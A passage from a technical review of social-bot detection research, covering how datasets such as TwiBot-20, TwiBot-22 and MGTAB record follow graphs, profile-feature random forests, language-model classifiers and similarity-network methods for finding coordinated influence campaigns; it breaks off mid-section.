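A graph convolutional layer averages over an account's neighbours, so it needs a list of them, which most public bot datasets lack. When Feng and colleagues introduced TwiBot-20, they compared eight detectors using it and two older datasets, cresci-2017 and PAN-19. They reported a score for the graph network of Ali Alhosseini and colleagues only on TwiBot-20. Cresci-2017 has the profiles and posts of about 14,000 accounts and PAN-19 has only posts, so neither records who follows whom.

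A GCN can still run on a dataset that does not record neighbours if every account has only a self-loop, but its score then measures the account features alone. In the TwiBot-22 paper, Feng and colleagues class one older detector as partly graph-based because its inputs include the numbers of followers and followed accounts, and it runs on every dataset they tried. A GCN cannot use these counts in place of edges, because they do not identify the neighbours whose features it averages.

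That paper compares 35 detectors on nine datasets, but it reports scores for six graph neural networks, including the basic GCN, BotRGCN and the relational graph transformer, on only three of them. Feng's own group compiled two of those three, so the evidence on these detectors is narrow.

Feng and colleagues also went through the Bot Repository, a public collection that listed 18 bot datasets in 2022, and found that only TwiBot-20 and cresci-2015 explicitly recorded a graph. They concluded that future datasets should provide one.

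Their count conflicts with an earlier claim. In the TwiBot-20 paper, the group called its dataset the first public one for bot detection with follow relationships, "to the best of our knowledge". The paper mentions cresci-2015 as an early dataset of genuine accounts and fake followers, but omits it from the tables comparing what each dataset contains. The claim looks mistaken, since cresci-2015 has follower and following edges. The 2013 spammer data that Ali Alhosseini and colleagues used also recorded links, although it may not have been released publicly.

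The TwiBot-22 paper gives two sizes for cresci-2015, 5,301 accounts in a table (1,950 people and 3,351 bots) and 7,251 in the text. The difference is exactly 1,950, so the text probably counts the people twice. The table also lists 7,086,134 edges and 2,827,757 posts. If one edge links each post to its author, the remaining 4.26 million or so edges are follows, about 800 per account. Follows that lead outside the 5,301 accounts can be used for averaging neighbours' features only if the dataset also has features for those outside accounts.

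### TwiBot-20 and its support set

Feng and colleagues collected TwiBot-20 between July and September 2020, starting from 40 seed accounts in politics, business, entertainment and sport, including Nancy Pelosi's and Amazon's. They also used as seeds some people who had commented on related posts or been active in related hashtags.

A program searched outward from each seed breadth-first, visiting all the accounts at one distance before going further. The seed is layer 0, its followers and the accounts it follows are layer 1, and so on to layer 3. The program stored the posts and profile of each account in these layers, but it recorded neighbours only for layers 0 to 2 and left the list of neighbours empty for layer 3.

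The resulting dataset has 229,573 accounts by the original count and 229,580 by the group's later count. Feng and colleagues split the 11,826 labelled accounts 7:2:1 into training, validation and test sets, and call the other 217,754 the "support set".

The unlabelled support accounts still contribute their features to the averages. Suppose a known bot follows 19 accounts that all joined in the same week and have never posted. The average of their features reflects this pattern, so training on the one labelled bot can teach the network that such a neighbourhood is suspicious, even if nobody has labelled the 19 accounts.

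Without its support set, TwiBot-20 would have few follow edges. It has 227,979 in total, calculated by subtracting the number of posts from the total number of edges. The original paper gives 455,958, exactly twice as many, presumably because it counts each link once from each end. If every support account is linked to at least one labelled account, those links make up at least 217,754 of the edges. That leaves at most 10,225 between labelled accounts, which is fewer than one per labelled account.

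The TwiBot-20 graph has only about one edge per account, although Feng and colleagues call it dense. Connecting all 229,580 accounts would take at least 229,579 edges, and the graph has 227,979, so it must consist of at least 1,601 separate pieces. *Studying Social Networks at Scale* (2014) describes a nearly complete crawl of Twitter from July 2012, with 505 million accounts and 23 billion follow links. Those accounts had a mean of 45.6 followers but a median of 1, so a short list of neighbours does not always mean that some are missing.

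### What a truncated neighbourhood does to the second layer

TwiBot-20 must be missing many neighbours. Amazon's account alone has millions of followers, so a full three-layer search from it would have collected far more than the dataset's 230,000 accounts. The paper does not mention a limit on neighbours per account. But the dataset averages 19 edges per labelled account, and Cai and colleagues found that Twitter's interface returned 20 randomly chosen neighbours per query, which suggests a cap of about 20.

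If so, most neighbourhoods in the dataset are stars. A labelled account at the centre is linked to about 20 neighbours, most of which have no other recorded link. The table below gives the weights that GCN layers produce in such a star, leaving out W and σ as in the earlier worked example. Counting self-loops, a central account with 20 neighbours has 21 edges, and each neighbour has 2.

| Weight in the central account's new row | One layer | Two layers |
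|---|---|---|
| Its own features | 0.048 | 0.478 |
| Each neighbour's features | 0.154 | 0.085 |
| Own share of the total | 1.5% | 22% |

The second layer brings in no new accounts. After the first layer, each neighbour's row combines its own features with the central account's, so the second layer returns much of the central account's data to it. If the graph included the neighbours' other neighbours, some of that weight would go to them. This may be one reason, alongside over-smoothing, why two layers were enough for BotRGCN on TwiBot-20.

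Truncation also distorts the normalisation, because the layer reduces the contribution of accounts with many links but counts only recorded links. A celebrity with ten million followers and one recorded edge gets the same weight as an obscure account with one follower.

Ran, Xiao and Xu (2025), in *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model*, offer a way to measure the loss. They count 30 possible patterns that a target account can form with two others in a directed follow graph. In six first-order patterns, the target is linked to both others. In 15 closed patterns, every pair of accounts is linked, and in nine second-order patterns, the target reaches one account through the other. The centre of a star can form only the six first-order patterns.

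They also derive a ceiling on what a pattern can contribute. Let p₁ be the share of bots that have the pattern around them and p₂ the share of people. Then the highest AUC that a detector can reach with that pattern alone is

AUC = 1/2 + (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)/2

The limit comes from comparing one random bot with one random person. If either has the pattern, a perfect detector can rank the pair correctly. If neither does, it can only guess, and is right half the time. With p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.1, the highest possible chance of a correct ranking is 0.64. If a truncated crawl halves both shares, the limit drops to 0.57, and no choice of network can raise it. The formula covers a single pattern, so a detector that combines several can do better.

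Truncated crawls are common in network data. The *Twitter followers (2009)* entry in Netzschleuder, an online catalogue of networks, describes a crawl of 2,502 users and up to about 500 of the accounts each one followed. Almost all the other accounts in the network have only incoming edges, so they appear to follow nobody.

### TwiBot-22

For TwiBot-22, Feng and colleagues changed how the search chose neighbours. They started in January 2022 from the account of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. For each account they expanded, they retrieved 1,000 followers and, apparently, 1,000 followed accounts (the paper prints "followers" twice), and added six of these to the dataset. They then picked the next account at random from those not yet expanded.

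To choose the six, the program picked one profile field at random, such as follower count, account age or verification, and one of two rules. The "distribution diversity" rule takes equal numbers of neighbours with the highest values, neighbours with the lowest values, and neighbours picked at random from the rest. The "value diversity" rule is more likely to pick neighbours whose values are further from that of the account being expanded. The aim was to cover many types of account. As a result, the recorded links probably join dissimilar accounts more often than Twitter's links did.

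The group then collected posts, lists and hashtags. The finished graph has 1,000,000 accounts, which models labelled by extending 1,000 expert judgements. In total, it has 92.9 million nodes of four types and 170.2 million edges of 14 types.

Most of those edges do not connect accounts. About 88 million join an account to a post it wrote, and another 66 million join a post to a hashtag. Only two types run directly from account to account:

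| Edge type | Number | Share of all edges |
|---|---|---|
| following (A follows B) | 2,626,979 | 1.5% |
| followers (B follows A) | 1,116,655 | 0.7% |
| the other twelve | 166,442,303 | 97.8% |

That is 3.7 follow edges per account. The number of distinct follows may be lower, since a link could appear once under each type.

The data include interactions, but a network that uses only accounts as nodes cannot read them directly. If A reposts something by B, the graph has an edge from A to A's post, one from that post to B's original, and one between the original and B. This three-step path is too long for a two-layer network, so researchers have to compress it into a single edge from A to B. LukasDrews97 (2023) did this in *Twitter Bot Detection using Graph Neural Networks*, a reimplementation of BotRGCN on GitHub, and reports that adding repost edges to the follow edges raised F1 from 50.4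 to 57.4. However, Feng and colleagues got 57.5 from BotRGCN with its usual follow edges, so the gain may partly reflect a weak baseline.

### MGTAB and newer datasets

*MGTAB* (2023) describes a dataset whose only nodes are accounts. The researchers started with 100 seed accounts that were discussing Japan's plan to release nuclear wastewater into the sea. Experts picked 73 of them for their influence, and the other 27 were a random sample. A breadth-first search from these seeds gathered 1.55 million accounts. The researchers then removed accounts without followers or followed accounts, along with those not closely related to the topic, which left 410,199. Experts labelled 10,199 of these, 27% of them as bots, and the other 400,000 serve as a support set. The filtering means the dataset lacks isolated accounts, for which a graph-based detector has the least information.

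MGTAB has seven types of edge. Five have a direction: follower, friend (an account that the user follows), mention, reply and quote. The other two, for shared web addresses and shared hashtags, have none. For these, the researchers set the edge's weight to the average, over all the items e that accounts i and j share, of

log( (1/Nᵢ)(1/Nⱼ) / p(e)² )

where Nᵢ is the number of items account i has used and p(e) is how common the item is. Suppose one account has used 10 hashtags and another 20. With natural logarithms, sharing a hashtag that makes up one in a thousand uses gives a weight of 8.5, and sharing one that makes up one in twenty gives 0.7.

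The graph has over 100 million edges, more than 240 per account. Many are probably hashtag matches, since a hashtag used by 10,000 accounts connects about 50 million pairs of accounts.

The researchers also trained several networks on different sets of edges, using a tenth of the labelled accounts for training. These are the accuracies for bot detection:

| Edges | GCN | BotRGCN |
|---|---|---|
| Follower and friend | 83.6% | 86.9% |
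| Mention, reply and quote | 86.2% | 86.6% |
| Shared hashtag | 76.3% | 83.1% |
| All six of these | 82.5% | 87.2% |

The hashtag links, which often join strangers, lowered the GCN's accuracy when the researchers combined all the edge types. BotRGCN, which has separate weights for each type, did slightly better with all six types than with any smaller set. It could not have used separate weights if the dataset had merged the types into one list of edges.

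Few later datasets add new links between accounts. Ran and colleagues, writing at the end of 2025, still used cresci-2015, TwiBot-20, TwiBot-22 and MGTAB as their four benchmarks, and *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) still describes TwiBot-22 as providing the graph structure that current detectors need. Wu's *SNMDat2.0* adds images and videos to TwiBot-20 but keeps the same 227,979 follow edges. Lu and colleagues tested their detector on Fox8-23, a set of language-model bots, but it records no links, so it can't be used to test the argument that neighbours matter more once bots can write like people. *RoGBot* (2025) computes edges from text and profile data, so it can be used on PAN-19, but these edges add no information about whom an account knows.

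### What a dataset should record

The MGTAB results are a good reason to record the type of each edge. Datasets should document direction just as carefully, because the names are easy to swap. In the TwiBot-22 paper, "following" means that A follows B, but LukasDrews97 calls the same 2,626,979 edges the "follower relation", so a dataset should define each edge type in a full sentence. Netzschleuder's *Twitter sample (2014)* describes a worse case, a graph of 16 million follow edges whose source does not document the direction of the edges, the seeds or the order of the crawl.

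Time matters because coordinated bots can often be detected by how they act together. The Rome bots reposted their candidate within minutes, and a bought batch of followers may arrive in one night. TwiBot-22 has a creation time for each post but describes a follow edge only by its source and target. *twAwler* (2018), a program for downloading Twitter data, stores follow edges with timestamps. It also builds separate directed graphs for reposts, mentions, replies and quotes, weighted by how often each interaction occurred.

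Completeness is the easiest to check, since profiles usually state how many followers an account has and how many accounts it follows. If an account has 300 followers and follows 200 others, and the dataset has 20 of those 500 links, its coverage is 4%. Publishing that figure for every account would let researchers separate accounts with few neighbours from accounts whose neighbours were not collected. The empty neighbour lists for layer 3 of TwiBot-20 make the two hard to tell apart. A dataset should also state any cap on the number of neighbours and how the crawler chose which to keep, because a random 20 and the latest 20 can give different impressions of the same account.

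Labelling neighbours takes a lot of work, and unlike a GCN, other methods need those labels. Ran and colleagues split their 30 patterns into 114 by the labels of the surrounding accounts, so following two bots is a different pattern from following a bot and a person. An unlabelled neighbour fits none of the 114. Measuring homophily also requires labels on both accounts joined by an edge. In TwiBot-20 only 5% of accounts have labels, and by the estimate above at most 10,225 edges join two of them, so a homophily figure for that dataset covers less than a twentieth of its edges.

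## The case for judging each account by its own record

Detectors that use only an account's own profile and posts avoid the problem of missing neighbours. On Twitter, every post came with a copy of its author's profile, so one request for an account's recent posts returned both. Classifying 20 new accounts therefore took 20 requests, whereas the two-step network that Cai and colleagues tested also needed data on 552 other accounts.

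There are other practical arguments for using only an account's own data. Most platforms show some version of the same fields, such as post and follower counts, even where they hide the lists of who follows whom. Someone who appeals against a "bot" label can get an explanation that mentions only their own account, and can check it. A graph-based score depends partly on strangers, whose behaviour the owner can't change and whose data somebody has to collect. *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2023) lists user privacy and the harm that false positives do to innocent users among the field's main challenges, but it also recommends looking at networks for signs of coordination.

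These advantages matter only if an account's own record is enough to classify it accurately.

### A forest on twenty profile features

Detecting bots from a few profile numbers is an older approach than graph-based detection. *Disinformation and Social Bot Operations* (2017), on the French presidential election of that year, describes a detector with ten features, including the numbers of posts, followers, followed accounts and likes. With these features, a random forest reached 93% accuracy, and logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features, reached 92%.

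Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*, used twenty features. Eight come straight from the profile. They are the numbers of posts, followers, followed accounts, likes and lists that include the account, plus three yes/no fields for verification, the default profile and the background image. The researchers calculated the other twelve:

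- five rates, each of which divides one of the counts by the account's age in hours;
- the ratio of followers to followed accounts;
- the lengths of the screen name, display name and description, and the number of digits in each of the two names;
- a likelihood score for the screen name, since some bots have random strings as names.

For a screen name of k characters, the likelihood is

L = ( ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) )^(1/(k−1))

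where P is the frequency of a pair of adjacent characters, estimated from over two million real screen names. Taking the root stops long names from scoring lower just because they are long. Yang and colleagues left out age as a feature in its own right. An account's age in a dataset depends on when researchers collected it, and including it lowered accuracy.

Each of the forest's 100 decision trees trains on a random sample of the accounts and applies a sequence of yes/no tests, such as whether an account gains more than two followers a day. If 73 of the trees classify an account as a bot, the account's score is about 0.73.

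Yang and colleagues had eight labelled datasets to train on, which gave 247 combinations containing both bots and people. They trained a random forest on each combination, ranked the forests in six tests and kept the one with the smallest product of ranks. That forest was trained on five of the datasets, and it matched or beat the forest trained on all eight in every test. On three of four datasets that it had not trained on, it had a higher AUC than Botometer, a public detector with over 1,000 features. Both detectors did poorly on the two datasets that people had labelled by hand.

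The forest is fast because it needs little data. Botometer needed each account's latest 200 posts and recent mentions of it, which limited a user to 43,200 accounts a day. Twitter's interface returned profiles alone at 8.6 million a day, about 200 times as many. Anyone already collecting posts did not need even those requests, because each post came with a copy of its author's profile. That copy showed the account as it was at that moment, so researchers could also score old archives. On a desktop computer the forest scored a post in about 96 microseconds, fast enough for almost 900 million a day, when Twitter's users were publishing about 500 million.

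Researchers can also explain a score that depends on twenty features. Yang and colleagues used SHAP, which splits a model's output into a contribution from each feature. Verification and large numbers of likes and followers push the score towards human, while a long screen name and a fast-growing list of followed accounts push it towards bot. The contributions interact, so having few likes counts less against an account that is gaining followers quickly.

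Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the random forest cannot detect coordination. They excluded a dataset of stock-market bots from training because its labels depended on similarities between accounts' timelines, which cannot be seen in any single profile.

### Why the first graph detector lost to the forest

When Feng and colleagues introduced TwiBot-20 in 2021, they ran this forest and seven other detectors on it. These are six of the results:

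| Detector | Input | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest of Yang and colleagues | profile | 0.819 | 0.855 |
| Recurrent neural network | profile, posts | 0.817 | 0.752 |
| Forest with other hand-made features | profile, posts | 0.746 | 0.782 |
| Recurrent neural network | posts | 0.713 | 0.753 |
| Graph network of Ali Alhosseini and colleagues | profile, links | 0.681 | 0.732 |
| Botometer | profile, posts, links | 0.558 | 0.489 |

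In Feng and colleagues' own table, a detector that used only the profile came first and the two that used links came fifth and sixth. These results hardly support their conclusion that a robust detector should use as much information as possible. The profile-only detector, a random forest, had some help from the labels, because the labellers counted every verified account as human and verification is one of its features.

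The forest scored 0.985 on cresci-2017, an older dataset, but that is weak evidence for judging accounts by their records. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, found that a single yes/no test classifies 98% of the accounts in cresci-2017 correctly. At least two different tests do this, and one works only because the sample of genuine users came from an earlier study of natural disasters. On most of the benchmarks they examined, very small decision trees came close to the best published scores. A profile-based detector can therefore do well by learning how a dataset was collected. TwiBot-20 is harder, so the forest's lead there is more interesting.

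One reason a weak graph model can lose to a good feature model is that links do not replace missing information about the account itself. The graph network's original design has six features, which do not include verification or any rate or ratio. A neural network could in principle learn to compute the ratio of followers to followed accounts, but it would have to do so from about 8,300 labelled training accounts, whereas the forest receives the ratio as an input.

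Decision trees and neural networks also handle large numbers differently. Each test in a tree compares a number with a threshold, so one million followers and ten million give the same result if both are above the threshold. A neural network multiplies the number by a weight, so a few celebrities' follower counts can have far more influence than everyone else's unless the counts are rescaled first.

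Neighbour data can also make classification worse. TwiBot-20 probably includes only about 20 neighbours for most labelled accounts, however many they really had. If the average over those 20 has little to do with the label, the classifier can learn chance patterns from it.

A classifier that uses follow edges can do worse than one that judges each account separately. *Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided Feature Integration*, a recent paper, reports a test of both kinds on 30,000 accounts from TwiBot-22, half of them bots. CatBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it, classified 71.6% of accounts correctly from numerical profile data alone and 72.0% with encoded posts and profile pictures added. An R-GCN given all the same features plus the follow edges got 69.1%.

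The researchers blame the sampling, which cut every link to an account outside the 30,000. If bots and people linked to each other at random, a sample like this would keep about 3,400 of the dataset's 3.7 million follow edges, or one for every nine accounts. Most accounts would then have no neighbours, and the R-GCN would classify them as an ordinary neural network does. On that estimate, the experiment mostly shows that trees beat a neural network on the same account records, and gives little evidence about whether neighbours help.

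### Encoding posts and prompting language models

Posts hold much more information than a profile. A text-based detector usually runs them through an encoder such as RoBERTa and averages the resulting vectors, as BotRGCN does. A small trained layer then converts the average into a score for each class. Fine-tuning also adjusts the encoder's weights.

Averaging an account's posts can hide the few harmful ones. If five of a bot's 200 posts are scam links and the rest are harmless, the scam links make up 2.5% of the average, and the account looks almost entirely harmless.

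Large language models allow a different method, in which the model is given a description of the account in words and asked whether it is a bot. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Bot Say?*, built five such classifiers. The first used the profile, written out as text. The second used the posts, together with similar posts from labelled accounts; it classified the posts separately and took a majority vote. The third used both profile and posts. The last two also used descriptions of the account's followers and the accounts it followed, one in random order and the other with the most similar accounts first. A majority vote of the five gave the final classification.

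The researchers tried the models as they came, with 16 labelled examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled accounts. Fine-tuning made a large difference. With profile data from TwiBot-20, ChatGPT's accuracy was 76.6% before it and 81.2% after, and with posts it went from 56.6% to 76.7%. These are the accuracies of the fine-tuned ChatGPT judges:

| Input | TwiBot-20 | TwiBot-22 |
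|---|---|---|
| Profile | 81.2% | 72.4% |
| Posts | 76.7% | 72.7% |
| Profile and posts | 86.2% | 72.1% |
| The same, plus neighbours in random order | 89.0% | 71.8% |
| The same, plus neighbours by similarity | 88.3% | 72.7% |
| Majority vote of all five | 89.9% | 76.9% |

The published precision and recall imply that about half the accounts in the TwiBot-22 test sample were bots, so always guessing the more common class would be about 50% accurate on that sample, compared with 86% on the full dataset.

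Given only the profile, ChatGPT did no better on TwiBot-20 than the random forest, which scored 81.6% in the same experiments. Profile fields seem to support an accuracy of a little over 80% on that dataset, whichever model is used. Adding posts raised ChatGPT's accuracy by five points, and adding neighbours in random order raised it by almost three more. On TwiBot-22, neither addition helped, but combining the votes of all five judges did. The forest scored only 62.3% there and found a quarter of the bots. Fine-tuning a large model takes far more computing than training a forest, but it used 1,000 labels, while the full training sets contain roughly 8,000 for TwiBot-20 and 700,000 for TwiBot-22.

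*A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (Veit and Lones, 2025) compared encoders with generative models on five samples of 1,000 accounts from TwiBot-22. Given only profile data, RoBERTa classified 77.0% of accounts correctly, while Qwen2.5-7B, the best generative model, classified 56.9% correctly. Mistral-7B gave no usable answer for 45% of the accounts. Adding each account's latest three posts lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points and Qwen's by 15.6. Finally, Veit and Lones tuned RoBERTa's training settings and gave the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen four labelled examples and some hints about what to look for, after which RoBERTa reached 77.4% and Qwen 65.5%.

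Veit and Lones conclude that encoders are better where labelled data is available, but they compared encoders trained on labelled accounts with generative models that had no such training. Feng and colleagues' fine-tuned ChatGPT, also a generative model, was 72.4% accurate with similar data, so training probably accounts for much of the gap between the two kinds of model.

Other work confirms that an untrained language model is a poor judge. La Gatta et al. (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, prompted Llama 3.1 8B without any examples and measured 51% accuracy on TwiBot-20, below the 56% from calling every account a bot. Because the model is small, the result does not settle how well the strongest models of 2026 would do.

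Posts helped on TwiBot-20 but not on TwiBot-22. On TwiBot-22, adding text to the profile did not improve accuracy, or slightly lowered it, in tests by Feng and colleagues, in tests by Veit and Lones, and in the CatBoost experiment.

### Summarising accounts so that a detector works on new data

Datasets record different profile fields and numbers of posts, so a detector built for one often can't run on another, and its scores usually fall when it can. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by turning every account into a text with the same layout. Each profile field has a fixed place, filled with a word such as "unknown" if the dataset lacks that field. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then summarises the account's posts under the headings theme, sentiment, emotion, style and purpose.

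A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learns to classify the resulting texts. Its training loss has three parts:

L = L_cls + 0.2 · L_adv + 0.2 · L_con

L_cls is the ordinary classification loss. For L_adv, a second classifier predicts which dataset an account came from, and training adjusts the main model to make this prediction harder, which removes clues specific to one dataset. L_con pulls together the vectors of accounts that have the same label but come from different datasets, and pushes apart the vectors of bots and people.

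Qiao and colleagues trained a model on 13 datasets and tested it on two others, TwiBot-20 and Fox8-23, the set of language-model bots. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 79.8% on TwiBot-20 and 96.4% on Fox8-23. The TwiBot-20 figure is about two points below what Yang and colleagues' forest achieved when trained on TwiBot-20 itself. Removing the two extra losses lowered accuracy by about 2.7 points on each test set. Summaries worked better than raw posts. They raised accuracy from 90.5% to 96.4% on Fox8-23 but did not improve it on TwiBot-20. Hiding a fifth of the available profile fields lowered accuracy on TwiBot-20 by nearly six points.

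The same researchers then tested what these account vectors do for graph networks. They trained several networks on cresci-2015 and tested them on TwiBot-20, first with ordinary encodings of profile and posts and then with the vectors from their own model:

| Network | Ordinary features | New features |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 56.1% | 79.1% |
| Graph attention network | 64.0% | 79.2% |
| BotRGCN | 62.7% | 79.5% |
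| Relational graph transformer | 69.9% | 79.6% |
| Summary model without a graph | – | 79.8% |

The choice of network changed accuracy by up to 14 points with ordinary features but by only half a point with the new ones, and with the new features no network beat the model without a graph. This is the clearest evidence that a graph detector's score can depend mainly on the features it starts from. Part of the gain must come from extra training data, since the new features draw on 13 datasets and the networks had only one. The test also puts the graph at a disadvantage, because the networks learned to use links by training on bots sold as fake followers, and TwiBot-20's bots are more varied.

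### What an operator controls

Researchers who favour graph methods reply that a bot's operator writes its whole record. Ran and colleagues argue that language models now produce human-like profiles and posts, so detectors that depend on either will struggle. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) criticises older detectors with fixed rules on the same grounds, since bots can evade them by staying within the thresholds.

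There is some evidence that operators change their bots' behaviour to avoid detection. Bots could once be identified by how much they posted, but Feng and colleagues found that the bots in TwiBot-20 had posted less than the human users. The bots posted in bursts and then went silent for long periods, which Feng and colleagues interpret as a way to avoid detection. A detector that treated a high total as suspicious would have flagged the wrong accounts.

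However, operators can't edit an account's creation date or directly set its follower count. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* reports a random forest that used only such fields, profile settings and the form of the names. On 2,432 accounts it had an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for a forest that used simple features of the text, such as the number of links and hashtags. Using both raised the AUC only to 0.981. The dataset makes the task look easier than it is, since 46% of its human accounts are verified, against 1% of its bots. Much of the forest's success may come from separating well-known people from obscure bots, and an ordinary person with few followers would be harder to classify.

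Those who favour judging each account by its own record also point out that an operator chooses whom a bot follows. Feng and colleagues, whose earlier detectors depended on follow edges, treat these links as easy to alter because a language model can suggest whom to follow or unfollow. They consider follower counts and creation dates harder to manipulate. If they are right, the graph's advantage has to come from the accounts that follow a bot, which its operator can buy but can't control. A profile already shows how many followers an account has, so the neighbourhood data adds only who those followers are.

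## The case for looking for coordination instead of automation

The detectors described so far try to decide whether a single account is a bot. Some researchers think that is the wrong question to ask about influence campaigns, so they look for groups of accounts that act together, whether people or software run them. A campaign works by having many accounts push the same message. Hired staff can do that by hand, and even a perfect bot detector would miss them. It would also flag harmless bots, such as one that reposts weather warnings.

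Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, give the sharing of usernames as an example of coordination. An account that changes its name is not unusual, but a group of accounts that pass names among themselves probably has one operator, and no single profile reveals this. Cresci's history of bot detection describes a shift from judging accounts individually to analysing groups, whose members need not follow one another. The standard benchmarks are little help in finding such groups. For example, Feng and colleagues labelled each account in TwiBot-22 as human or bot but did not record which accounts worked together.

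Most of this research concerns information operations, which are covert, often government-backed campaigns to sway public opinion. Meyer (2026), in *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen*, describes a Russian campaign known as Operation Overload or Matryoshka, which has aimed disinformation at state elections in Saxony-Anhalt, Mecklenburg-Vorpommern and Berlin since June 2026.

### Building a similarity network

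Pacheco and colleagues set out a general procedure for building a similarity network, in which an edge joins two accounts that behave alike. It starts with a guess about what a campaign's accounts would have in common, such as reposting the same posts, sharing the same links, using the same hashtags in the same order, or posting at the same moments. The researchers then record which accounts did what, and drop accounts that were too inactive to judge.

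The next step gives rare items more weight. Thousands of people repost a celebrity's joke, so two accounts that both did so have little in common. The usual weighting is TF-IDF, which comes from text search. In its simplest form it is

w(i,e) = (times account i shared item e) × ln( N / nₑ )

where N is the number of accounts and nₑ is the number that shared item e. An item that everybody shared has a weight of ln 1 = 0.

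Each account now has a row of weights, one per item. The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their rows:

sim(i,j) = Σₑ w(i,e) w(j,e) / ( √Σₑ w(i,e)² · √Σₑ w(j,e)² )

It is 1 if both accounts shared the same items in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common.

Suppose accounts a and b each reposted five posts, four of them the same. If every post has a weight of 1, the top of the fraction is 4 and each square root is √5, so their similarity is 4/5 = 0.8. Accounts c and d also reposted five posts each, but the only one in common is a viral post, so their similarity is 0.2. If 5,000 accounts in a set of 10,000 reposted the viral post and ten reposted each of the others, the rarity weights are 0.69 for the viral post and 6.9 for each of the others. With these weights, the similarity of c and d falls to 0.0025, while that of a and b, who share only obscure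 posts, stays at 0.8.

The researchers then delete every edge below a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the edge between a and b and removes the one between c and d. Without the rarity weights, a threshold of 0.1 would keep both, and if the other people who reposted the viral post had also reposted five posts each, it would join all 5,000 of them in one cluster. A threshold of 0.9 would delete even the edge between a and b. A higher threshold flags fewer innocent accounts but misses more of the campaign.

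Many studies set the threshold as a percentile, for example keeping the strongest 0.5% of edges. A percentile always leaves some edges, even if nobody in the data is coordinating. The accounts that still have edges form clusters, and Pacheco and colleagues recommend that a person read the posts in each cluster to judge what the group is doing.

### Five searches for coordination

Pacheco and colleagues ran this procedure on five sets of Twitter data.

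| Shared behaviour | Topic | Minimum activity | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usernames | any (a log of accounts checked with Botometer) | 10 log entries | all |
| Images | Hong Kong protests of 2019 | 5 posts with images | top 1% |
| Order of hashtags | US midterm elections of 2018 | 5 posts and 5 hashtags a day | all |
| Reposts | the White Helmets, a volunteer group in the Syrian war | 10 reposts | top 0.5% |
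| Posting times, in 30-minute slots | cryptocurrencies | 8 posts | top 0.5% |

The first search found 7,879 accounts that had shared usernames. One group of six accounts shared seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and appeared to be raising money from both sides. Among accounts posting about Hong Kong, the three main clusters had 315 members. One cluster supported the protesters and two opposed them. The reposts about the White Helmets also split into one group that supported the organisation and one that attacked it.

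The search for hashtag sequences found 1,809 accounts. The largest cluster on one day had 404 members, all posting through Backfire Trump, an app that sent the president a message whenever gun violence killed someone. Its users were presumably real people who had signed up to a cause.

Pacheco and colleagues could check bot scores in three of the five searches. Coordinated accounts were more likely than others to have high scores, but in two of the three searches most had scores typical of people, so a search for bots would have missed them.

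The evidence on accuracy is more limited. The researchers labelled accounts by hand to measure precision, which was low in the cryptocurrency search because many clusters were spam or advertising for other things. They had no list of all the coordinated accounts, so they could not measure how many the method missed.

### Degrees of coordination

Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, treat coordination as a matter of degree instead of using a fixed threshold to divide accounts into coordinated and uncoordinated ones. They collected 11.3 million tweets by 1.2 million users in the month before the vote, and studied the 10,782 accounts that had reposted most. These accounts, about 1% of the total, wrote or reposted 39% of the tweets.

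The researchers computed similarities from reposts in the way described above. In place of a fixed threshold, they used a filter that judges each edge against the other edges of the same account. Suppose an account has k edges, and one of them accounts for a share p of their total weight. If the weight were spread over the edges at random, the chance that an edge would have at least that share is

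(1 − p)^(k−1)

If an account has ten edges, the probability that an edge would get at least 40% of the account's weight by chance is 0.6⁹, or about 1%, so the filter keeps such an edge. For an edge with 10% of the weight, the probability is 39%, so it could easily be noise. The filter can keep a weak edge if it stands out among even weaker ones. After filtering, 276,775 edges remained.

Nizzoli and colleagues then looked for communities in the network, removed the weakest edges, looked again, and continued until no edges remained. They measured a community's coordination by the point at which it fell apart. On their scale, a group at 0.9 holds together when only the strongest 10% of edges are left.

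They found seven communities. The large Labour and Conservative ones had a small, tightly coordinated core and many loosely connected supporters. The most coordinated communities were small. Campaigners against the loan charge, a tax on disguised pay, stayed connected as a group up to a coordination value of about 0.9. Campaigners for women born in the 1950s, who had lost out when the state pension age rose, were best described by a value of about 0.8.

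On the same data, a fixed similarity threshold of 0.9, taken from earlier work by Pacheco's group, left only six edges in the network. At lower thresholds the Conservative cluster grew much faster than the Labour one, so the choice of threshold also affected which party seemed more coordinated.

Coordination had almost no correlation with Botometer's automation scores. Botometer makes many mistakes, so this is weaker evidence than a reliable measure of automation would give. The result still agrees with the findings of Pacheco and colleagues, and with the definitions of coordination and automation, since neither implies the other.

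### Finding state-backed campaigns

Neither study checked its results against a list of known campaign accounts, although in 2018 Twitter had begun publishing the tweets of accounts it had suspended for taking part in information operations. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) used 49 million of these tweets, from campaigns that originated in China, Cuba, Egypt and the UAE, Iran, Russia and Venezuela. For comparison, they added ordinary accounts that had used the same hashtags at the same time.

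They built one similarity network for each of five behaviours and first tested the thresholds that earlier researchers had used. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how many of the campaign accounts each network contained, as a range from the worst country to the best.

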